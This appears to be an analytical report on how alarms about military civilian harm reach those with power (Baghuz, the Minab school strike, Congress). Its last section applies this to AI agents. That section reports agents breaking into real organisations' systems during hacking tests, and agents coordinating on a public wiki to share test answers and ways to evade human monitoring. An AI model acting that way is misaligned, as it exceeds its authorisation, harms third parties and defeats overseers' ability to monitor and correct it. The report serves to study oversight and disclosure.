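These omissions affect how much we can learn when the military rejects an allegation. Suppose half of 100 allegations are true and investigators never uphold a false one. If they uphold 90% of the true ones, they reject 55 allegations, of which 5 (9%) are true. If they uphold only 30% of the true ones, they reject 85, of which 35 (41%) are true. In the second case, a rejection should lower our estimate of the probability that an allegation is true only from 50% to 41%.

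The reporters from the New Yorker podcast In the Dark who sued for the Haditha photographs also built a database of 781 possible war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan that the US military had investigated since 2001. Investigators dismissed at least 65% of the cases because they did not believe a crime had taken place. In 151 cases they found probable cause to suspect a crime or concluded that the use of force was unjustified. The reporters identified 572 people accused in those cases. Military courts and commanders convicted or punished some of them, but only 130 (23%) were convicted. Fewer than one in five of the accused were sentenced to any confinement, and the median sentence was eight months. The long sentences after Mahmudiyah and Maywand were therefore unusual.

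Some of this drop is expected, since probable cause is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The database also omits killings that nobody recorded as a possible crime.

Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group, used the Israeli military's own figures to count 1,260 complaints from 2017 to 2021 that soldiers had harmed Palestinians or their property. Eleven of them, about one in 115, led to indictments. The military advocate general's office decides whether to open criminal investigations, but it also advises commanders on which operations are lawful, so it may have to investigate something it approved.

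Many of the complaints may have been weak, and some Palestinian witnesses won't go to an Israeli base to give a statement, partly because of the system's record. In 2016 B'Tselem, another Israeli human rights group, announced that it would stop sending complaints to the military because it no longer believed they led to justice.

### Baghuz

On 18 March 2019 American aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, the last Syrian village that Islamic State held. A secretive special operations unit had called in the strike. Staff at the air operations centre in Qatar watched it on drone video. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an air force lawyer there, reported it as a possible war crime and asked for the evidence to be preserved.

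Dave Philipps and Eric Schmitt reported what followed in the New York Times on 13 November 2021, almost 32 months after the strike. The special operations unit assessed its own strike and found it lawful. An air force criminal investigator told Korsak that agents usually looked into civilian casualties only if there was a potential for media attention, a local outcry or the release of sensitive images. Korsak then complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Gene Tate, an evaluator there, pursued the case, but the report stalled and the office removed the strike from it. Tate lost his job after protesting. He and Korsak took the matter to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

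Korsak was about as good a person to raise an alarm as an overseer could hope for. He was an officer and a lawyer, he reported promptly, and the military had video. His alarm failed because everyone who could have confirmed it either had a stake in the strike or saw no pressing reason to act. The criminal investigator also implied that publicity could get a case opened when evidence alone could not.

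After the article, defence secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett, who was outside Central Command but had previously led the army's forces in the Middle East. In May 2022 the Pentagon published a short summary. Garrett found that the strike had killed 52 fighters, one of them a child, and four civilians, and that nobody had broken the laws of war. He criticised delays and poor record-keeping, but the Pentagon punished nobody. Central Command had earlier told the Times that about 80 people died, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it could not classify the other 60. Garrett thus identified 36 more fighters than Central Command had, but counted about 24 fewer deaths in total. The full report stayed secret, so outsiders could not check how he reached his figures.

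### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had just told parents to collect their children. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Airwars has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials interviewed for a Bloomberg investigation published that September. President Trump blamed Iran, but on 11 March The New York Times reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The same day, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that this assessment had led to a formal investigation. The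 public learned of the finding 11 days after the strike, from anonymous officials.

Investigators then interviewed service members involved in the strike and sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. On 19 May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". In late June Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and had seen nothing to make him believe that the United States was responsible, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

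In July, the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that nobody had yet asked for the intelligence review that is a standard part of the process. The coordinates had come from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as part of the neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. One official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and kept others from looking into it.

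Another official said the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. If so, that is a good reason to have ordered the intelligence review in March.

Bloomberg gives the fullest account of the causes, drawing on officials involved in the unreleased investigation. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it as "a cascade of preventable failures", although the newsletter's headline mentions only AI.

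The earliest failure was in the intelligence. Builders had walled the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019, almost seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system with no link to the main database, so the warning never reached the people choosing targets. Later warnings did reach them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three people who told CNN that the targeting software repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the alerts for "expediency".

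The cuts to Central Command's ten-person civilian-harm team had also removed people who might have noticed the error, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Even a full team might have missed it, because American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or over 100 for each of the ten people.

The pace depended on Maven, Palantir's targeting software. Work that once took hours took minutes, and some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had described speculation about AI as wrong. Both accounts could be true if people made the error in the database and the software's speed then gave others less chance to catch it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software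 was at fault. It has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is not whether a human or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In the Minab school case, investigators apparently did check, but their superiors have withheld the findings. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the investigators' report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would stay unpublished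 at least until after the elections of 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike (O'Connor, 2026).

Hegseth has a clear interest in the timing because, if Bloomberg's account is accurate, the report lists staff cuts made by his department among the causes. Commanders may have legitimate reasons to remove details about intelligence sources or the targeting software, but those reasons would justify deleting passages and have no connection with an election.

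Criminal charges seem unlikely. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that an attack on civilians must be wilful or indiscriminate to be a war crime, and that intent and knowledge are hard to establish. But in September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It said the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the report was not credible.

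A special trial counsel would decide whether to bring a manslaughter charge, but somebody would first have to send the counsel the evidence. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike, which also followed a mistaken identification, so publication may be the most that the families in Minab can expect.

### Judges in place of commanders

Australia and Britain eventually had judges investigate their special forces. A sociologist studying special forces for the Australian army had heard accounts of unlawful killings in Afghanistan. In 2016 the inspector general of the Australian Defence Force, whose office is outside the chain of command, appointed Paul Brereton, a judge and major general in the army reserve, to investigate them.

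Brereton's team interviewed 423 witnesses over four years. Its November 2020 report found credible information that 25 Australian soldiers had taken part in the 39 unlawful killings, as killers or accessories, and that none of the killings happened in the heat of battle. Patrols had routinely embellished their reports to make the killings appear to follow the rules, and headquarters had believed them.

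Brereton could force soldiers to answer questions, but prosecutors could not use the answers against the person who gave them. This rule helped the inquiry get at the truth but slowed prosecution, because a new civilian-led office had to gather its own evidence. The first murder charge came in March 2023, for a killing in 2012. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation had shown helmet-camera footage of it in 2020.

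Brereton placed criminal responsibility no higher than patrol commanders, finding that their superiors had not known about the killings. Even so, the government took medals from some former commanders in 2024. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Brereton was too generous to senior officers, because much of the report is secret.

The British military police spent years on Operation Northmoor, an investigation of alleged killings by special forces in Afghanistan, and closed it in 2019 without a prosecution. In 2022 the BBC programme Panorama reported that one squadron of the Special Air Service (SAS), an elite army unit, had killed 54 people in suspicious circumstances during a six-month tour. According to Panorama, a senior special forces officer had responded to the suspicions in 2011 by ordering a review of tactics instead of telling the military police. The reviewer questioned the unit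 but visited none of the scenes and interviewed no witnesses outside the military, and the commander of the SAS unit under suspicion signed the result.

The government announced a public inquiry under Lord Justice Haddon-Cave in December 2022, after two Afghan families went to court. The inquiry is examining both the killings and the military police's investigation of them. It can compel witnesses and read secret files, but it cannot convict anyone, and it hears much of the special forces evidence in private. A decade or more after the raids, witnesses have forgotten things, and investigators can no longer examine bedrooms for bullet marks.

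### Should armies investigate themselves?

Military investigators can see evidence that outsiders cannot. Airwars could name the dead in Minab, and anyone could buy the satellite images, but only an insider could have found the analyst's note from 2019. Military investigators also know the work, including what a pilot can see from a given height and how long a crew has to decide. An inquiry inside the command can lead to changes before the public sees any of it, as seems to have happened with the targeting procedures after Minab.

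Another argument for letting militaries investigate themselves is that commanders can be held criminally liable under international law if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their troops. A commander with no power to investigate could fairly say that punishing those crimes was someone else's job.

Outsiders can also be too ready to believe what they are told. British soldiers spent a decade under suspicion of murdering Iraqi detainees after a battle in 2004, before the Al-Sweady inquiry found in 2014 that the allegations were false and that some of the accusers had lied.

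These are good arguments for keeping soldiers involved, but weaker ones for letting a command control the result. Brereton and Haddon-Cave both had access to secret evidence and military expertise. The Al-Sweady inquiry, which cleared the soldiers, was also independent, and this made its verdict more believable. Commanders' responsibility for their troops gives them a duty to start an investigation, but not a right to decide when it ends or who reads it.

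The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in 2011, in a case about Iraqi civilians killed during Britain's occupation of Basra. It held that Britain had failed to investigate the deaths independently, partly because the military police were not free enough of the chain of command.

An independent investigation does not always lead to a prosecution. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in an American airstrike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. The strike killed dozens of civilians. German civilian prosecutors investigated Klein and closed the case the next year because they accepted that he had believed only insurgents were there. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found their investigation adequate. The prosecutors might have been wrong, but Klein's own commander did not make the decision.

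Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 also requires either the responsible minister or the inquiry's chair to publish the final report. They can withhold parts only for reasons such as a legal bar or a risk of harm to the public interest. No comparable duty covers an American commander's inquiry, which is why Hegseth's advisers could delay the Minab report until after an election.

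## Congress, and victims without a vote

Members of Congress had been asking for the Minab report since at least June 2026, months before Hegseth's advisers reportedly put it off until after the election. The members tried most of the tools a legislature has once an alarm reaches it.

### What a legislature can do with an alarm

A letter is the easiest tool for Congress to use. Any member can send one, but officials who ignore it face no direct penalty. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Luján (2026) published a letter from senators to Hegseth raising concern about civilian harm in Iran, including from anti-tank mines that had landed in villages and reportedly killed someone. In July ten Democrats led by Senator Warren asked him why the department had not carried out its civilian-harm plan and what it was doing to comply with the law. They wanted an answer by 19 July, according to the Office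 of Representative Crow (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson declined to answer questions about the letter from ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom.

Officials find a hearing harder to ignore because they have to answer in person. Napolio and Rezaee (2023) list four overlapping kinds of hearing: legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation. At a Senate hearing on the Iran war, Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals. He said it had not, although department policy required it to. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his staff had spent the weekend on the reports, and that only the Minab strike matched an American one. According to Just Security, this finding contradicts outside groups' reporting and is at odds with the military's own procedures. Gillibrand's question had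 prompted the review, but a weekend left little time for each of the nearly 40 cases.

A committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The chair or a majority of the committee normally has to approve it, so members of the minority party can often only request information by letter. If an official defies the order, Congress can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute.

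Control over spending gives Congress more leverage. In June 2026 AP (2026) reported that senators of both parties had added a provision to the annual defence bill that would bar Hegseth's office from spending more than a quarter of its travel funds until he handed over the unredacted Minab investigation, three investigations of strikes in Yemen, and unedited video of the boat strikes. A month later lawmakers publicly demanded the Minab findings again (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

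The condition would bind Hegseth only if the whole bill became law. In July Senate Democrats blocked the bill to protest the Iran war, and by late October the Senate had not advanced it, according to *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (Cassidy and Swick, 2026). Their protest thus held up a bill that might have forced the release of the findings on one of the war's worst strikes.

Even after Congress passes a law, the executive may disobey it. Cassidy and Swick point out that Congress cannot itself force the executive to comply, and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment. They also think many Republican members avoid confronting the president because he can back a rival in their next primary.

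### When legislators respond

An alarm gives a legislator a reason to act, but acting takes time and expertise that a small office may not have. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm*, studied a fight over the Environmental Protection Agency's proposal for tighter limits on smog and soot, which became final in 1997. They counted the arguments each of the 51 House Commerce Committee members made for or against the rule in letters to the agency and at five hearings. They also asked 15 lobbyists how often they had contacted each member.

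Lobbyists on both sides mostly contacted members who already agreed with them. They compiled data, explained the research and drafted questions. One lobbyist recalled "panic calls" from congressional staff just before hearings. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical subcommittee member with environmentalist views would make about one argument for the rule with no contacts from health and environmental groups, and almost four with 30. Industry's allies made about ten more arguments against the rule after 80 contacts than after none. Lobbying did not noticeably move undecided members, and industry's campaign contributions had no detectable effect.

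This was a single, unusually prominent dispute, so the numbers may not apply to others. Lobbyists might also have concentrated on members who were going to speak anyway, although Hall and Miler tested for that and found no sign of it. If the pattern holds for military matters, campaigners can help a sympathetic senator ask better questions about a bombed village, but they will rarely win over an indifferent one.

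Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that congressional committees do a lot of patrolling, in addition to holding fire-alarm hearings where they summon the people responsible for a scandal. They examined the two committees with the broadest oversight duties from 1999 to 2021, which held 3,061 hearings, wrote 744 oversight reports and received 6,248 documents from the Government Accountability Office. Only 42% of the oversight reports were connected with a hearing. Selin and Moore think routine hearings may be more common than high-profile ones. At one routine hearing in 2011, senators asked whether food-service contractors were overcharging the government, and the chair remarked that the room was not full.

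Some of this patrolling has declined. The House committee received about 271 documents a year from the Government Accountability Office around 2000 and 87 a year in 2019 and 2020. MacDonald (2023) analyzed fifty years of transcripts from the committee that Hall and Miler studied and found that its oversight of officials fell from the late 1980s onward.

Party also seems to affect oversight. Committees pay less attention to the executive when the president's party controls the chamber, according to *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023). Selin and Moore found little such relationship in the two committees they studied, but they also counted hearings about private companies. Committee staff told them that a hearing needs a "villain", and a committee run by the president's party can find one in business. MacDonald and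 McGrath (2016) add that committees often answer fire alarms in ways that make their chairs look good to constituents and interest groups, which raises the question of how committees respond when the people harmed are neither.

### The argument from political voice

Legislators in McCubbins and Schwartz's account want to be re-elected. Applied to an armed force, their case for relying on alarms needs three premises.

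1. The people whom the force harms notice the harm and know who caused it.
2. They can reach a legislator, or somebody can do it for them.
3. The legislator gains something by helping.

If all three hold, legislators will hear about serious abuses and respond without searching for them. If the third is false, they may hear and do nothing, even though the alarm is true and easy to verify.

Foreign civilians usually meet the first condition, since they know when a bomb has killed their family, but they may not know whose bomb it was. Basim Razzo waited 15 months for the Coalition to confirm that it had destroyed his house in Mosul. Prisoners know who is abusing them, but often cannot tell anyone outside. At Abu Ghraib they could talk to the Red Cross, which passed their accounts to the authorities in confidence.

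The second and third conditions are much harder to meet. A Yemeni widow has no representative in Congress, and a senator who spends a week on her case has a week less for voters in their own state. The senator may do it out of conscience, but the theory doesn't predict it.

Selin and Moore describe an apparent counterexample. In July 2019 ProPublica revealed a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants, who cannot vote either. A House committee investigated, and reported more than two years later that the agency had known about the misconduct for years and had been lenient with offenders. But the agents had also posted doctored images of members of Congress, so the committee had its own reasons to be angry. The president's opponents also controlled the House.

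### Assaulted service members and bombed civilians

American service members who are sexually assaulted by colleagues are better able to get Congress's attention. They vote, and so do their parents, who live in every congressional district. They have formed groups such as Protect Our Defenders and can testify in person about what happened to them.

| | Service members assaulted by colleagues | Civilians harmed by American strikes abroad |
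|---|---|---|
| Who lobbies | Victims, their families and victims' groups | Mostly human rights groups speaking for victims |
| First law requiring a Pentagon-wide policy | 2004 | 2018 |
| Official estimate of unreported cases | Survey about every two years | None |
| Who decides what to do about a case | Prosecutors outside the chain of command, since December 2023 | Usually the command that carried out the strike, at least at first |

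The 14-year gap between the two laws may overstate how much longer foreign civilians waited. Navy and marine aviators assaulted dozens of women at the Tailhook convention in Las Vegas in 1991, 13 years before the 2004 law. American bombing in Afghanistan began in 2001, 17 years before the 2018 law. Counted from those events, service members waited almost as long. Their votes also did not bring quick success on the reform they most wanted. Gillibrand first proposed moving prosecutions away from commanders in 2013 and won 55 of the 60 Senate votes she needed the next year, but a version became law only in December 2021.

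The two groups differ more in how the law is enforced. Federal law led the Army to keep anonymous reporting of sexual harassment in August 2026, but it did not stop the Pentagon from cutting most of its civilian-harm staff.

Votes are not the only possible explanation. Prosecuting a sergeant for rape does not restrict how a general fights, and investigators can interview the victim at an American base. An air strike involves secret intelligence, and the witnesses may live under an enemy's rule. Victims of the same drone campaign make a closer comparison. In January 2015 an American drone strike near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama announced the deaths that April and apologised publicly, while families of Pakistani civilians killed in the campaign rarely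 got even an acknowledgement. The hostages were plainly innocent, which made the apology easier. Like the Pakistanis, Lo Porto was not an American voter, but he had an allied government to ask about him.

### Who speaks for people without a vote

Advocacy groups are one substitute, and they helped win the casualty-reporting law. In 2003, after documenting deaths in Afghanistan, Marla Ruzicka founded the group now called the Center for Civilians in Conflict. She worked with Senator Patrick Leahy to get American aid for war victims in Afghanistan and in Iraq, where a suicide bomber killed her in 2005. Leahy was already sympathetic, and Ruzicka brought him names and facts, the kind of help Hall and Miler describe.

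Host governments can press harder, because foreign troops need their cooperation. In August 2008 an American air strike hit the Afghan village of Azizabad. The US military first reported five to seven civilian deaths, while Afghan and United Nations investigators counted about 90. President Hamid Karzai denounced the strike, and General David McKiernan, who commanded NATO's forces, tightened the rules on air strikes within weeks. An American review later accepted 33 civilian deaths. McKiernan's successor, Stanley McChrystal, further restricted strikes on houses in July 2009.

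The United Nations counted 828 civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces in 2008 and 596 in 2009, a fall of 28% while more American troops were arriving. Tighter rules on bombing are a likely cause, though other changes may have contributed. This kind of pressure works only for civilians whose government is allied with the forces that harm them. Iran's government could not threaten to withdraw its cooperation after Minab, and nobody in Raqqa could have asked Islamic State to negotiate for them.

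Allied parliaments can also ask questions that victims cannot. On the night of 2 June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up, wrecking the surrounding neighbourhood and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch defence ministry learned within weeks that civilians had probably died. That same month the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, told parliament that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes.

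The families did not know which country's aircraft had carried out the strike, so even the first condition was not met. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed in October 2019, more than four years after the strike, that the aircraft were Dutch. Hennis-Plasschaert's successor, Ank Bijleveld, confirmed the report, admitted that parliament had received wrong information, and survived a vote of no confidence. The government paid for rebuilding projects in Hawija instead of compensating families individually. In January 2025 an official commission found that the information given to parliament had been incorrect and incomplete.

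Dutch legislators had no voters in Hawija, but many were angry that a minister had misled them, and their interest in being told the truth happened to serve the victims. In the Belgian case, a committee with access to secrets could check an accusation for itself, while the Dutch parliament had to wait for journalists.

The United States helped found a group of countries that discusses how to protect civilians in war. The group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without an American delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

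Commanders sometimes protect civilians for military reasons. McChrystal believed that killing civilians created insurgents. Luke Condra and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). They estimated that a typical incident with civilian casualties in Afghanistan led to about six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They found no similar effect in Iraq, so the military argument may be weaker in some wars. It is probably also less persuasive when a country bombs from a distance and has no soldiers who need the villagers' goodwill.

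*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth polled his top commanders in early 2025 about cutting the civilian-harm programme. He offered three choices: cut 65% of the staff but keep the programme running, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine commanders chose the first, which preserved the most, and two refused all three and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of "target misidentification". Hegseth made deep cuts anyway, as civilian control of the military allows. Commanders' support for the programme therefore does not protect foreign civilians when the commanders' superior disagrees.

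### The clash of May 2026

The inspector general's findings on the programme led to a confrontation in the House Armed Services Committee that month. Army Times dates it to the Friday after the report came out, while Just Security dates it to the day the report came out. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Driscoll acknowledged the Pentagon's legal obligations and suggested that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption. Smith replied that the programme seemed to be "gutted".

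Jason Crow, a Democrat who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, argued that American forces had lost the support of both countries' people and needed to understand how to win it. Like McChrystal, he appealed to the needs of the war effort. That is a sensible way to persuade an army secretary, but it suggests how little a legislator expects the victims' own claims to matter.

The Pentagon had already asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law requiring the Center, but the law stayed in force. Congress also kept funding the work in fiscal 2026, at a reduced level, although Just Security's author could not establish whether the department had spent the money on it. Smith could embarrass Driscoll, but as a member of the minority he could not set the committee's agenda or issue a subpoena on his own.

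### Do voters punish cruelty to foreigners?

There is good evidence that voters care about people other than themselves, which the argument from political voice overlooks. For *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (2019), Robert Johns and Graeme Davies ran four survey experiments in Britain and the United States, in which they described a possible military operation and varied the number of foreign civilians it would kill. Support was consistently lower when the death toll was higher, and it made little difference whether the victims were Christian or Muslim.

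The effects were moderate, and concern for foreigners can give way when American lives are at stake. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% said they would approve.

The Detainee Treatment Act is better evidence for the objection than either survey. It became law 20 months after the Abu Ghraib broadcast, and the Senate had backed McCain's ban on cruel treatment by 90 votes to 9. The prisoners could not vote for any of the senators, but they had an unusual advocate in McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner of war in Vietnam and could argue that the ban would help protect captured Americans.

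So legislators will sometimes act for people who cannot reward them, but they, and usually their voters, need to know what happened. Johns and Davies told their respondents how many civilians would die. Americans who voted on 3 November 2026 knew that a missile had hit the school in Minab, but they had to rely on anonymous officials quoted in the press for the investigators' findings on why.

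## Who could raise the alarm about an AI agent

The families in Hawija knew that a bomb had hit them, but not whose it was. People harmed by an AI agent may not notice the harm, or may blame it on a human hacker. During tests in 2026, agents from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI entered the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic at first made contact with two of the three organisations its agents had entered, and neither had noticed anything.

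A report about an AI agent has to get through the same alarm chain as a report about a platoon. For an agent, the person with power is whoever can stop it or its maker. Six kinds of witness could start the chain.

| Possible alarm-raiser | What they can see | What may keep them quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their request and the result, rarely the steps between | Satisfaction with the result, or fear of blame |
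| People affected | Damage, or odd activity on their systems | Not knowing that an AI acted, or whose it was |
| AI company employees | Transcripts, test results, internal discussions | Confidentiality agreements, shares, careers |
| Outside testers | The tests they run | Dependence on the company, or their own part in the mistake |
| Regulators | Mostly what companies report to them | Confidentiality, and narrow reporting duties |
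| Other AI systems | Logs and messages, at great speed | No channel for a report, or the same faults as the agent |

Users are the people closest to what an AI agent does, but they are often poor witnesses. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a place in a sold-out fitness class. The request led to what Axios calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack. A user who gets the place he wanted has little reason to ask how, and one who finds out may worry that the police will treat him as the hacker.

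### The intrusions of 2026

The first intrusion became public because the victim caught it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. The attack had run from 9 to 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face detected it with the help of AI, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point the company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test.

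That announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Before releasing a new model, AI companies measure how well it can hack, usually by having it attack a made-up company on a closed network. The security firm Irregular built some of these exercises for Anthropic, and the networks used in them were mistakenly open to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that reviewers started on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. Each run had left a transcript, and Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could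 have read the transcripts more thoroughly.

The search also missed an intrusion from January. Anthropic's staff found it in August, in an overlooked batch of transcripts, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic disclosed this fourth case that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

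Irregular had made the same mistake in tests for other companies, and says it told all of them in late July. Within about a week, Meta announced that one of its models had entered another company's system. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) dates the statement to Wednesday 5 August, and ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) dates it to the next day. Meta promised a report after it finished investigating.

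Google contacted the organisations that its Gemini model had entered in May but made no public announcement. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Google confirmed it on 18 September (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took most of these actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended the runs within an hour.

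| Agents | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, within days | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's, first three cases | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's, fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | September, from Anthropic |
| Meta's | Not stated | Unclear, but Irregular told its clients in late July | 5 or 6 August, from Meta |
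| Google's | May | Unclear, but Irregular told its clients in late July | 18 September, from the Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security staff, on 28 July | 4 August, from AISI |

Hugging Face's discovery seems to have led to most of the others, exposing failures at companies it had no connection with. Without it, Anthropic might not have looked at its old tests that month, and Irregular might not have known it had anything to tell Meta and Google. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI tools, and few victims will be as well equipped.

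### Google's reason for silence

Google kept quiet because it did not consider the episode an example of misalignment, meaning a model's failure to act as people intended. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes a Google executive who said the model "acted appropriately" because it took the sites for part of the test and stopped each time. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that Google said the intrusions did no damage. Google did tell the victims, which was its most urgent duty.

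Anthropic's experience casts doubt on this reasoning. In July it also mainly blamed the test set-up, and wrote that Claude believed the real systems were simulated. After six more weeks of analysis it withdrew the claim, concluding that its models had discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. One model had stopped when it recognised a real target, as Google says Gemini did. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so the original stop may have been luck.

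Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, which is better evidence than one stop. But Google has not named the companies or the version of the model, so outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's check. A company that publishes only what it considers misalignment must first decide whether a case qualifies, which is the hardest question, and it usually decides in its own favour before anyone else hears of the case.

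### The wiki

In another case, people at the company reportedly knew and said nothing in public. From 11 May to 2 July, agents believed to be OpenAI's posted messages to each other on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. They were working on timed tests, and they swapped answers and tips for avoiding human monitoring. TechSpot reports that researchers counted 14,666 edits under 3,103 names.

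The wiki's moderators were deleting pages by June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. But the story came out only after independent researchers found the pages in late August and Reuters reported on them in early September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes the researchers' evidence that OpenAI knew. Visitors linked to the company had looked at the wiki shortly before the activity abruptly stopped. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not address the claim about executives.

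OpenAI later called the episode misalignment and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such episodes. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had already asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said it refused to answer. The outside researchers OpenAI brought in to examine that attack could not have found the wiki, because the company had limited their review to roughly the week of the breach, much as Sanchez had limited the Abu Ghraib inquiry.

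After the story came out, other people joined the search, and volunteers kept finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have done so without the researchers and Reuters.

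The volunteers could do this because the agents had written on a public website. Nobody outside Anthropic or Irregular could have read the transcripts from April, just as no villager could have read the analyst's note about the school in Minab.

### Duties to report incidents

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The term is narrowly defined. It covers loss of control or theft of a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside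 tests designed to elicit this and only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

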